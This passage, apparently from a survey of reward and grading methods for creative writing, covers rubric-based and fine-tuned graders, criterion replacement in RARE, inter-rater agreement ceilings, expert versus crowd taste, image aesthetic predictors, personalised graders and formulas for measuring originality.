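Fine-tuning the weak grader on the expert's full critiques worked much better, achieving about 80% of the possible gain with the smaller training sets and all of it with the largest. With a grader trained on the same number of stories but only the expert's scores, expert ratings fell within 200 steps in every round. The researchers also showed a grader the expert's comments without the scores and trained it on the gradings it produced. This grader did as well as one that had seen both, so the comments must contain most of the information in the scores.

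No people judged any of these stories, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. They also repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for AI research. The uncorrected grader achieved 39% of the possible gain, and rubrics did no better, at about 35%. A more capable grader may need less guidance, or the rubrics may have left out what the grader was missing.

### Replacing criteria that every draft meets

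A rubric can also stop being useful once the writer has learned to satisfy it. GRPO depends only on differences between drafts' scores, so a criterion on which every draft gets full marks provides no training signal. Tian and colleagues call such a criterion saturated. Their method, RARE, replaces it with one based on differences among the current drafts.

RARE was tested on scripts for short videos. GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric of three to eight criteria for each request after comparing eight scripts by the untrained writer model, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. During training, the writer model produced eight scripts at a time, and another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, marked them. GPT-5.4 could replace up to three criteria at a time if all eight scripts got full marks on them. Qwen3.7-Plus then marked the same scripts on the new criteria, and their other marks stayed the same. RARE never replaces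 a criterion on which every script does badly, since the writer model may still need to learn it.

In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story included everything the request asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the clues. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained. The new criterion separated the scripts, but it reflects a particular taste, since some ghost stories leave the haunting unexplained on purpose.

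In RARE, GPT-5.4 reads the drafts before it writes the replacement criteria, so it can add criteria of the kind Sadler noted, which emerge only from a particular piece of work. Lv and colleagues' rubric writer can't do this because it is given only the question.

Tian and colleagues compared replacements that reward a strength with replacements that penalise a flaw. GPT-5.4 scored scripts for 596 new requests on 12 fixed measures, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

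| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacements that reward strengths | 74.0 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements that penalise flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria based on flaws may work better because fewer of the new ones were satisfied immediately. They created differences among the eight scripts in 78% of updates, compared with 68% for criteria based on strengths. Replacing criteria has a small drawback, though, because in a sample from the end of training, about one in ten new scripts no longer got full marks on the criteria that RARE had removed.

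GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, the original criteria and the replacements, and also gave the final scores, so its preferences could account for some of the 3.8-point gain over fixed rubrics. A better check came from five computer science PhD students, who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. Three students judged each pair, and the majority preferred the RARE script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine. The students chose by overall quality, and their instructions told them to consider fulfilment of the request, story coherence, filmability and dramatic effect. This is fairly good evidence that replacing saturated criteria improves these scripts, though human verdicts played no part in choosing the criteria.

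### Accuracy compared with a reward model

None of these four studies compares a derived rubric with a reward model trained on the same human-labelled pairs. Lv and colleagues' 65.7% is lower than the 78% that reward models reached on LitBench, but the two test sets may differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers could make a direct comparison fairly easily by training a scalar reward model on Lv and colleagues' training pairs and testing it on their 570 or so test pairs.

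Ye and Benton's experiment is the closest substitute, because their rubrics and fine-tuned graders were meant to reproduce the same expert's standard. The rubrics achieved 35% of the possible gain and the fine-tuned graders 80 to 100%, which suggests that much of the standard was lost when a model condensed it into a rubric. But the fine-tuned graders also learned from more of the expert's gradings, and Qwen3-8B may have been unable to apply the rubrics properly. Giving the same rubrics to a stronger grader would help show whether the problem was their wording or Qwen3-8B's ability to apply them. The expert was also a language model, and human taste could be easier or harder to put into words.

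### Transfer to new genres

There is also little evidence on whether derived rubrics work for new kinds of writing. Lv and colleagues included every topic in both the training and test questions, so their rubric writer was never tested on an unfamiliar one. Tian and colleagues trained a separate rubric writer for each of three types of video, and for two tasks outside scriptwriting. RARE beat fixed rubrics on all of them, which shows that the procedure can be repeated but not that criteria learned for one genre suit another.

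Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between writing models by having six models revise their drafts using rubrics from different sources. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.864 on WritingBench with rubrics from the small rubric model, compared with 0.838 with human-curated rubrics. All the tasks came from the same benchmark, so the experiment did not test transfer to new genres.

Researchers could test genre transfer by training a rubric writer on readers' choices between stories in some genres, such as mystery and romance, then measuring its accuracy on others, such as horror and literary fiction. They should also run the test on a reward model trained on the same pairs. Written criteria may have an advantage because they are easier to correct than a reward model's individual preferences. An editor can read a rubric for a new genre and delete what doesn't belong, such as a requirement that every mystery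 be solved.

### Whether the stated reasons explain the verdict

A derived rubric explains the grader's verdict in the sense that the program computes each total from the marks, so anyone can see which criteria put one text ahead. A generative reward model's written reasons may not show what determined its verdict. But the rubric's marks come from a language model, which could mark every criterion according to its general impression of the text. Lv and colleagues have it mark one criterion at a time, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

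R_pref rewards a rubric for picking the report the experts preferred, even if its criteria don't explain their choice. If the preferred report is both better argued and better organised, a rubric about organisation earns the same reward as one about argument. Training can therefore keep a criterion that often accompanies quality, even if no expert cared about it.

It is hard to tell from the finished rubrics how much the experts' choices shaped them. One of Lv and colleagues' examples, for a report on common network failures, has 13 criteria, including a clear structure, an analysis of causes and a penalty for listing failures without analysing them. GPT-5 could probably have written much the same list without seeing any expert's choice, and those choices may have mostly affected which criteria were selected and how they were weighted.

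Lv and colleagues asked every expert for a short reason for each choice, but used them only to check the quality of the labels. Researchers could compare the reasons with the criteria that contributed most to each verdict. Frequent matches would be encouraging, although people's accounts of their own choices can be wrong.

Changing the text would be a more direct test. Suppose that, according to a rubric, the asylum story lost to the shower story because it had no clues to prepare readers for its ending. An editor could add a clue without lengthening the story, and new readers could compare the revised version with the shower story. If a larger share of readers now chose the asylum story, and an equally large edit elsewhere in it made no such difference, the lack of clues was probably part of the reason it lost.

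## Whose taste sets the standard

A fiction teacher, a regular on r/WritingPrompts and a reader who hates gore might disagree about whether an added clue improves the asylum story. A grader trained on the judgments of one of them could misjudge what the others would like, so anyone who trains a grader has to decide whose judgments it should predict.

### Four possible targets

Expert consensus is what qualified judges tend to agree on when they read the same texts, while average crowd preference is what most people in a large group choose when comparing texts side by side. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model that grades images by crowd preference. Its developers trained it on about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard that compares more than 100 image generators.

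A grader can also aim to predict one reader's preference, regardless of what others think. The last target is popularity, measured by counting actions such as buying a book or upvoting a story. Unlike crowd preference, popularity also depends on how many people came across the work. A story that nobody opened has no upvotes, even though it might win most side-by-side comparisons.

The tastes a grader could learn are easy to confuse because each can supply preference pairs. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gathers 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, in areas including creative writing, humour and mathematics. It counts an area as creative if people in the field, such as editors, juries and voters, decide what a work is worth. But juries and voters can disagree, so a grader trained on prizes and one trained on votes may learn different standards.

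### Qualified judges as a standard

The classic argument for letting experts set the standard is David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a property of the object. But he still thought some verdicts were better than others, and that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton was plainly wrong. His standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense and delicate taste, have judged and compared many works, and have set their prejudices aside.

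Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good but tastes slightly of leather, and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and a key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Judgments of fiction can seldom be confirmed this way, though a researcher could plant a small flaw in a story and see which judges notice it.

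In her 1982 work with expert readers, Teresa Amabile turned a similar idea into a procedure, the Consensual Assessment Technique. People who know the field rate a set of works independently and in random order. They compare the works with one another and use their own sense of what is creative, because the researcher gives them no definition. If their ratings agree well enough, the average becomes the measure of creativity. The technique needs no rubric and, unlike Hume's essay, includes a test of whether the judges agree.

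The main objection to both proposals is that someone must first choose the judges. The definition is circular if good stories are the ones good critics like and good critics are the ones who like good stories. Hume replied that whether a critic has practice or prejudices is a question of fact that people can settle with evidence. This answer works fairly well for practice but less well for delicacy, which is hard to establish without something like the key in Hume's wine-tasting story.

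Agreement among judges can't settle the choice either, since judges who took similar writing courses may share the same conventions. Researchers also disagree about how much expertise Amabile's procedure needs. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas report in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* that most of the evidence favours experts, or people with some relevant training, over the general public.

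Hume accepted that readers could have different favourites among good works. He wrote that a man's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that it would be pointless to argue him out of his preference.

### Chance-corrected agreement and the agreement ceiling

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading because some of it is luck. If two raters each answer "yes" to 90% of questions without reading the stories, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected agreement, such as the kappa that Chakrabarty and colleagues reported for the TTCW, removes this luck:

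κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two careless raters get a kappa of 0.

Disagreement between raters also limits how accurate a grader can appear. Suppose most readers prefer one story in each pair, and each rater independently picks that story 75% of the time. Two raters agree when both pick it or both pick the other story, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, their kappa is 0.25.

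A perfect grader for this crowd would always pick the majority favourite. If the labels come from single raters, it will match them only 75% of the time. That is the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy a grader can reach when the labels themselves disagree. If each label is instead a vote of three raters, the vote picks the favourite when at least two of them do:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

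The ceiling is 84% with three raters, about 90% with five and above 99% with 25. A grader that scores 74% is therefore close to the ceiling if one person labelled each pair, but ten points below it if three people did. The 62.5% agreement between two raters is not a ceiling, though Lv and colleagues treated their equivalent figure as one.

The calculation assumes that readers' majority preference is equally strong on every pair. Suppose instead that readers are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A single rater still picks the same story as a perfect grader 75% of the time, but a vote of three does no better, because extra votes don't help on pairs with no favourite. A researcher with one label per pair can't tell these two situations apart. A researcher with 25 labels per pair can, because a split of 19 to 6 looks quite different from one of 13 to 12.

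### Twenty-five ratings for each response

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected labels at that density for Infinity-Chat, a collection of real chatbot requests that have many good answers. The paper is better known for showing how much answers from different models resemble each other. The researchers took 50 requests with 15 responses each and had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also formed ten pairs of responses per request and had 25 people compare each pair, which added 12,500 labels for a total of 31,250.

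The 2,296 raters were online workers whose first language was English, and 85% were from the United States, Britain or Canada. They judged how well a response achieved the user's goal, so the ratings measure their views of usefulness as much as their taste.

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from six reward models and from two LLM judges, each judge using two sets of instructions. They also tested perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. On average, the reward models' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.33 and the judges' at 0.31. Scores based on perplexity did slightly better, at 0.36. The reward models varied widely, with one reaching 0.46 and another only 0.08. All these graders date from 2025 or earlier.

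The researchers then looked only at responses with similar human ratings, and the correlations fell. They conclude that graders are poorly calibrated for alternatives of comparable quality. But narrowing the range of quality lowers a correlation even if the graders are no less accurate. Height and weight, for example, are clearly correlated among adults in general, but much less so among adults between 170 and 172 centimetres tall.

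A standard formula gives the expected size of this effect. If r is the original correlation and u is the spread of ratings in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group, the new correlation should be:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the middle 80% have about 0.66 times the spread of the full set. The reward models' correlation should then fall from 0.33 to 0.23, even if the models judge these responses as well as any others. The table compares the correlations Jiang and colleagues found with the ones this formula predicts (in brackets).

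| Grader | All responses | Most similar 80% | Most similar 60% | Most similar 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.18 (0.23) | 0.18 (0.16) | 0.10 (0.10) |
| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.16 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.15) | 0.12 (0.09) |
| Predictability | 0.36 | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.24 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.11) |

The results fall on both sides of the prediction and match it on average, so little or none of the effect seems to remain. The real ratings may not follow a bell curve, and a proper check would use their actual distribution.

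Jiang and colleagues also selected the most similar responses separately for each request. The reward models' correlation then fell only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30 for the most similar 40%. This result is inconclusive because some requests get better responses than others, which keeps the overall range wide. It does suggest that much of the original correlation comes from differences between requests, which don't help a grader choose between two answers to the same request.

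The evidence about disagreement is weaker. For the 120 responses with the most scattered ratings, the reward models' correlation was 0.29, close to the original. It dropped to −0.07 for the 30 most scattered, but with so few responses, a true correlation of 0.33 could easily come out between 0 and 0.6. The result also depends on the measure of disagreement, since the correlation for the top 30 was 0.38 when the researchers ranked responses by the share of raters outside the largest group. In addition, a response can't average close to 1 or 5 unless most raters agree about it, so choosing responses with scattered ratings narrows the range of averages, which can lower the correlation.

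The study therefore doesn't show that graders are especially weak on close or divisive cases. Whatever their cause, the low correlations are still a practical problem for anyone choosing between good drafts. If a reward model scores one of two equally liked answers much higher than the other, the gap doesn't reflect the raters' preferences.

### Experts and the public on the same stories

Averaging over more raters helps only if they are all measuring the same thing with random error. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested this by having different kinds of judges rate the same stories. They asked 60 people and 60 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write creative stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After removing unsuitable entries, they had 431 stories.

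The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience. The non-experts were 96 online workers, and each of the 273 stories received ratings from five of them. The LLM judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. All the judges rated each story's creativity from 1 to 5 and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. The reliability column shows how closely judges of the same kind agreed, where 1 is full agreement.

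| Judges | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, AI stories | Reliability | Authorship guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.62–0.90 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 0.43–0.71 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 0.86–0.94 | 71% |

The experts preferred the human stories by more than a point, and the non-experts preferred the AI stories by almost the same margin. More non-expert votes would only have made the disagreement with the experts more certain. Given one human story and one AI story, a grader fitted to the non-experts would usually pick the one the experts liked less.

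The LLM judges agreed with one another most closely and disagreed with the experts most strongly. High agreement within a group therefore doesn't make it a good stand-in for another group. Here, an LLM judge matches non-experts' judgments much better than experts'.

The researchers tested which features of the stories predicted their ratings. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed in meaning from others written around the same words. Non-experts and LLM judges rated those stories lower and favoured stories with a larger number of different words. But the AI stories were longer and more alike, so both features partly indicate whether a person or an AI wrote a story. The experts may have valued unusual ideas, or marked down writing they recognised as AI-generated.

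The non-experts, though, usually recognized the AI stories and still rated them as more creative than the human ones. When they explained how they had told the two apart, they described AI stories as wordy and lacking depth, and human ones as simpler and more enjoyable. They may have taken elaborate language as a sign of creativity without liking it more.

The study had only two experts, and neither was a professional writer. All the judges also received detailed definitions of creativity and related terms, which departs from Amabile's procedure. Ordinary readers don't always favour machines either. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, they rated human and AI stories almost equally. Still, the reversal between experts and ordinary readers is so large that a developer should at least check for one before using crowd ratings as a cheap substitute for expert ones.

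### The taste behind an image filter

Image models show how the taste of a small group can become a general standard. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores from 1 to 10 how much people would like a picture. LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets, used it to select images from a collection of 5.86 billion. Stability AI then trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selection.

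The predictor learned from three sets of ratings. About 60% of its training images were photographs from an English-language photography contest site, with about 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images, which came from the web. LAION's founder, who built the predictor alone, said he combined the three sets according to his "subjective taste".

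Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and counted those that scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, 208 passed. Only one of 762 works by Picasso passed, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Learning mostly from photographers plausibly explains these scores, but the developers of Stable Diffusion were not trying to build a generator for photographers.

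The team also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. None from its Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman departments reached 6.5. This may be partly because many of these images show single objects, such as vases, and the predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures of scenes and people. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) similarly criticises earlier audits of image graders for not separating the effect of an attribute from that of a picture's composition. This objection applies less to the WikiArt results because they mostly compare pictures with other pictures.

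The predictor was trained only on the average of the contest site's ratings for each photograph, so a photograph that everyone rated 6 had the same target score as one that half the voters rated 10 and the other half rated 2. Averaging removed information about how much voters disagreed. The researchers who first collected the ratings found that the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional, for instance in technique.

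Developers can also remove disagreement before training starts. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of HPSv3, another image grader, selected their data. Raters first had to match professional artists' choices 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering gives cleaner labels and a higher agreement ceiling, but it discards the pairs that show where tastes differ. HPSv3 scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15. One painting is weak evidence about a grader meant for generated images, but the low score is unsurprising for a grader trained only on pairs where raters clearly agreed.

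### Modelling individual taste

Averages can also favour work that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half of a group loves lavish description and the other half hates it. The first half rates a lavish story 9 and a plain one 3, the second half does the reverse, and both rate a moderate story 6.5. The moderate story has the highest average, at 6.5 against 6 for each of the others, so a grader fitted to the averages would recommend it to everyone.

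A personalised grader predicts what one reader would choose, and it can be more accurate than the best shared grader. In the earlier example, a perfect shared grader matched individual raters 75% of the time. If the other 25% of choices always come from the same people, who like different stories, a grader that knows each person's taste could reach 100%. If everyone departs from the majority at random, perhaps because they are tired, knowing the person won't help and the maximum stays at 75%.

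Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, built separate models for 101 readers. They combined five existing studies, with 1,471 stories in all, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in mood. The idea behind their method is that reader j values story i according to a personal weighted sum:

Uⱼ(xᵢ) = Σ wⱼ𝑓 xᵢ𝑓

Here xᵢ𝑓 is the amount of feature 𝑓 in the story and wⱼ𝑓 is how much the reader cares about it. In practice, the researchers trained a random forest for each reader, which can also learn how features interact. It uses the differences between two stories' features to predict which story the reader rated higher.

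Marco and colleagues then grouped readers whose models relied on similar features. One group was mostly ordinary readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly experts, whose choices depended more on variety of topics, rhythm and mood. Literature students fell into both groups. The grouping didn't use information about who was an expert, so the split is some evidence that expertise goes with a distinct taste.

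However, the experts and the ordinary readers read different stories. The experts compared AI stories with work by professionals, including the *New Yorker* stories from the TTCW study, while 68 of the ordinary readers compared short film synopses by amateurs and a small language model. A feature can affect a reader's preferences only if it varies among the stories that person reads, so the texts may explain some of the difference between the groups. The study by Ismayilzada and colleagues is better evidence on this point because all its judges saw stories from the same set. Neither the groups nor the weights show how much better a model fitted to one reader would predict that reader's choices than a shared model would.

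The main obstacle to building a grader for each reader is that each person provides too little data. A person who rates 12 stories provides up to 66 pairs, but they cover only 12 stories. Infinity-Chat's 31,250 labels are enough to describe its raters as a group, but the average of about 14 per rater is too few to describe most of them individually. One remedy is to use mostly the same grader for everyone and fit only a small part to each person, as Hashemi and colleagues did when combining the answers to their nine questions.

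Another approach infers from a text what kind of reader might like it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models describe who might prefer each response in a pair, including the one the original rater rejected. In a set of memory aids for learners, the ones raters chose tended to suit people who like step-by-step explanations, and the rejected ones tended to suit people who like whimsy or stories. An ordinary reward model trained on these choices would learn to score whimsy lower, whereas a system that uses the descriptions could offer it to people who want it. But the descriptions are guesses about imagined readers, and the method has not been shown to work for fiction.

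A grader for each group of readers would need less data than one for each person. Marco and colleagues cite earlier research on literary quality that recommends this approach, on the grounds that readers with similar backgrounds give consistent verdicts. Such a grader would still average away differences within the group, and someone would have to decide which groups should get one.

Personalisation also assumes that a reader's past choices are a good guide to what they should read next. Hume thought that practice and comparison improve taste, so a reader who has met few strange stories may reject one now and love it after reading ten more. A grader fitted to the early choices would keep strange stories from that reader, so their taste would have no chance to change. Researchers could test how stable individual taste is by showing people the same pairs again some months later. If those who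 disagreed with the majority make the same choices again, the disagreement probably reflects their taste, which a personalised grader could learn.

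## Measuring originality

Readers with very different tastes can agree that a metaphor is worn out if they have all seen it before. Comparing time to a river was a new idea the first time but not the thousandth, even though the words were identical. If a grader that reads one text at a time gives "time is a river" 7 out of 10, it will still give the line 7 after a thousand users have received it from a chatbot, because its input hasn't changed.

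### Originality, surprise, diversity and value

A work is original to the extent that its ideas, form or wording don't appear in earlier works. Close reading of the text alone can't establish this, but a reader who remembers many earlier works may be able to judge it.

Surprise depends on a reader's expectations. The ending of the shower story may surprise someone who has never read a twist ending and bore someone who has read fifty, but it is equally original compared with earlier twist endings in both cases. Diversity is a property of a set of works, and a diverse set can contain nothing original, such as ten metaphors that compare time to ten different well-worn things. Value is how good a work is, and a new work isn't necessarily good. The metaphor "time is a stapler" may well be new, but it is merely odd unless there is a reason for the comparison.

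*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual definition in psychology, that creative work must be both novel and appropriate. The philosopher Margaret Boden requires it to be surprising as well. A measure of originality covers only part of creativity under either definition.

### Formulas for novelty

To compute a text's perplexity, or unpredictability, a language model reads it from left to right and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

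PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model is given the words "time is" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "a" as the next word, then 0.08 to "river" as the word after that. The perplexity of "a river" is 1/√(0.5 × 0.08), or 5, the same as if each word had been one of five equally likely options. If "stapler" has a probability of 0.00002 in the same position as "river", the perplexity of "a stapler" is about 316.

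Perplexity depends on earlier writing, because the model learned its probabilities from that writing. But a typo or a passage copied from an obscure book can raise perplexity as much as a fresh image does. Perplexity is also calculated from words rather than ideas, so a familiar plot in strange vocabulary can score higher than a new plot in plain sentences.

Other formulas look for repetition inside the text. The simplest divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and the same calculation works for pairs or triples of words. Long texts repeat more words, so a corrected version divides the number of different words by the number expected if someone drew C words at random from a vocabulary of V:

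E = V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

"Time is a river" has four different words out of four, so its uncorrected score is perfect. These formulas don't compare a text with any others, so a copied novel gets the same score as the original.

Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A program computes an embedding for each sentence in a story and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which is close to 1 for sentences with similar meanings. One common score is 1 minus the average similarity. If a story has three sentences with pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it scores 0.5. This score measures how far the story moves between subjects, so a jumble of unrelated sentences would score very high. Applying the same calculation between stories comes closer to measuring originality, and Ismayilzada and colleagues used it to find that their experts favoured stories unlike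 the others.

The Creativity Index compares a text with a large part of the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, define a text's L-uniqueness as the share of its words that don't belong to any sequence of L or more words found in a reference collection. The index adds up these shares, normally for L from 5 to 12:

CI = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂

Suppose a text is the ten-word sentence "She said that time is a river full of staplers", and "said that time is a river" also occurs on the web, but no other sequence of five or more words does, except those inside it. Four of the ten words lie outside the match, so U₅ and U₆ are both 0.4. No match has seven or more words, so the other six terms are 1, and the total is 6.8 out of 8. "Time is a river" on its own gets the full 8, because a four-word text contains no five-word sequence to look up.

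Lu and colleagues compared published novels, poems and speeches with passages by older models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. The human writing scored 66.2% higher for originality on average, with a gap of 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. For novels, the gap grew from 52.2% to 102.5% when the program also counted close paraphrases as matches, which suggests that the models often reworded existing passages. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

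A published text would score zero on the index if the collection contained it, so Lu and colleagues removed documents that copied or quoted the human texts. But they didn't restrict the collection to documents older than the text, so a phrase that later writers borrowed from Hemingway could still lower Hemingway's score. Newer models can score too high, because a passage copied from a private source that isn't in the collection looks new.

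### New wording and creative wording

Saakyan and colleagues tested how well the novelty of an expression's wording predicts whether writers judge it creative. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and had two OLMo models, whose training data is public, write 50 more. 26 professional writers judged individual expressions, counting one as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed novel. For each expression, the researchers computed a version of perplexity from how often its word sequences occur in the models' training data.

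An increase of one standard deviation in this score roughly doubled the odds that an expert would call an expression creative. Even so, about 91% of the verdicts on the most novel quarter of expressions were "not creative". The experts called only about 7% of all the preselected expressions novel, so almost any group of expressions would have had a high failure rate, and the 91% doesn't by itself show that the formula works badly.

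The creative expressions that the formula missed are stronger evidence against it. A quarter of them had below-average scores. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", whose word sequences are common. An expert admired it as a physical metaphor and as foreshadowing, both of which depend on the rest of the passage. GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" scored very high for novelty, but experts thought it didn't fit its context. In the OLMo passages, more novel expressions were less likely to make sense in context. The human passages did not show this trend, so the same score can mean different things depending on who wrote the text.

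On a separate dataset, an LLM judge's novelty ratings matched expert preferences somewhat more closely than the word-sequence measure did. A model trained on a huge amount of text may detect a stale image even when its exact wording is rare.

### Short answers to fixed questions

Psychologists have long measured originality with tests that call for very short answers. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object, such as a tin can. In the Divergent Association Task, they name words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and a program averages the embedding distances between the words.

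For short answers, a program can score originality by counting how many people gave the same answer. If 300 out of 1,000 people suggest using a can as a plant pot, the program can subtract that share from 1 and give the answer 0.7. An answer that only one person gives gets 0.999 even if it makes no sense, so these tests also need a check that the use would work.

Exact counting fails when people word the same idea differently. A learned scorer avoids this problem because it is trained on people's originality ratings of many answers. Its task is easier than a story grader's, because each answer contains one idea and people have answered questions about the same few objects many times. The scorer can learn that using a tin can as a plant pot or pencil holder gets a low rating, however people word it. The scorer stays fixed after training, so if a clever use for a tin can becomes popular next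 year, it will keep giving that use high marks. For an object missing from the training data, the scorer has to guess which answers are common.

Researchers also give these tests to language models. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a Gemma model answer the Alternative Uses Task as different personas, which a search procedure had made as unlike one another as possible. This raised diversity by 78.8% and originality by 26.1% compared with asking the question directly, and 98.5% of the answers were valid. It makes sense to score diversity and originality separately here, since varied personas could produce many different but ordinary uses. However, another language model made the automated judgments, so people may not notice the gain in originality.

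### The test on 200 stories

Tutone and colleagues tested novelty formulas and an LLM judge on whole stories. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each from other prompts on the forum. The 115 readers ranged from professors to people with no academic background. They read one story at a time without knowing who had written it, and rated it from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions: authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity.

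The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024 that hadn't written any of the stories. It rated each dimension in a new conversation so that its rating for fluency, for example, couldn't influence its rating for originality. The table shows the average ratings for five of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
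| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers found the AI stories more elaborate and more authentic, but there were no other clear differences. The judge gave every AI story full marks for originality, so its marks couldn't help anyone choose the most original one, although five different models had written them. For surprise in the human stories, the judge's marks had a correlation of 0.01 with the readers', so a high mark was almost useless for predicting whether readers were surprised. However, the judge's average mark for surprise was 4.77, which left it little room to rank the stories.

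The formulas did no better, with most correlations within 0.2 of zero. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity and at no more than 0.11 with any other dimension. Perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost all the ratings, most strongly with effectiveness (−0.23), so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. Stories with more varied sentence meanings also tended to get lower ratings, perhaps because some were disjointed.

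Tutone and colleagues also measured each story's perplexity, or how unpredictable its text was to the model, using the same Llama model that acted as the judge. The judge tended to give more predictable stories higher marks for originality. This may be partly because the AI stories were more predictable and also got full marks. The judge's creativity marks were most closely related to its elaboration marks and unrelated to its surprise marks, while readers' creativity ratings were closely related to novelty, originality and surprise.

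The human ratings are fairly imprecise. The readers gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at 0.25, an average of 2.2 ratings would correlate at only about 0.65 with the average of a very large group, so even a measure that perfectly matched the large group's average would score only about 0.65. Correcting for this would raise the Creativity Index's correlation from 0.07 to about 0.11, which is still very low.

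Translation is another weakness. Each story was available in English and Italian, and over 90% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so many readers may have judged them in a language model's prose. That could have hidden differences in style between the two groups of stories.

The study's definition of originality also required readers and the judge to consider how rare a story's approach was compared with other texts on the same topic, but they saw each story alone. They had to rely on whatever similar stories they had encountered before. A reader who had never visited the forum might admire a twist that its regular users had seen many times.

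### The preference for familiar text

Readers may also favour familiar writing, in which case a grader that predicts their choices perfectly would learn to mark down original work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before and text that is easy to process. Their equation adds the bias to the reward that a response y to a prompt x receives:

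r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is the response's true usefulness, and the last is noise. In the middle term, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, before preference training, gives to the response, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above 0, raters reward typical text even when it is no more useful.

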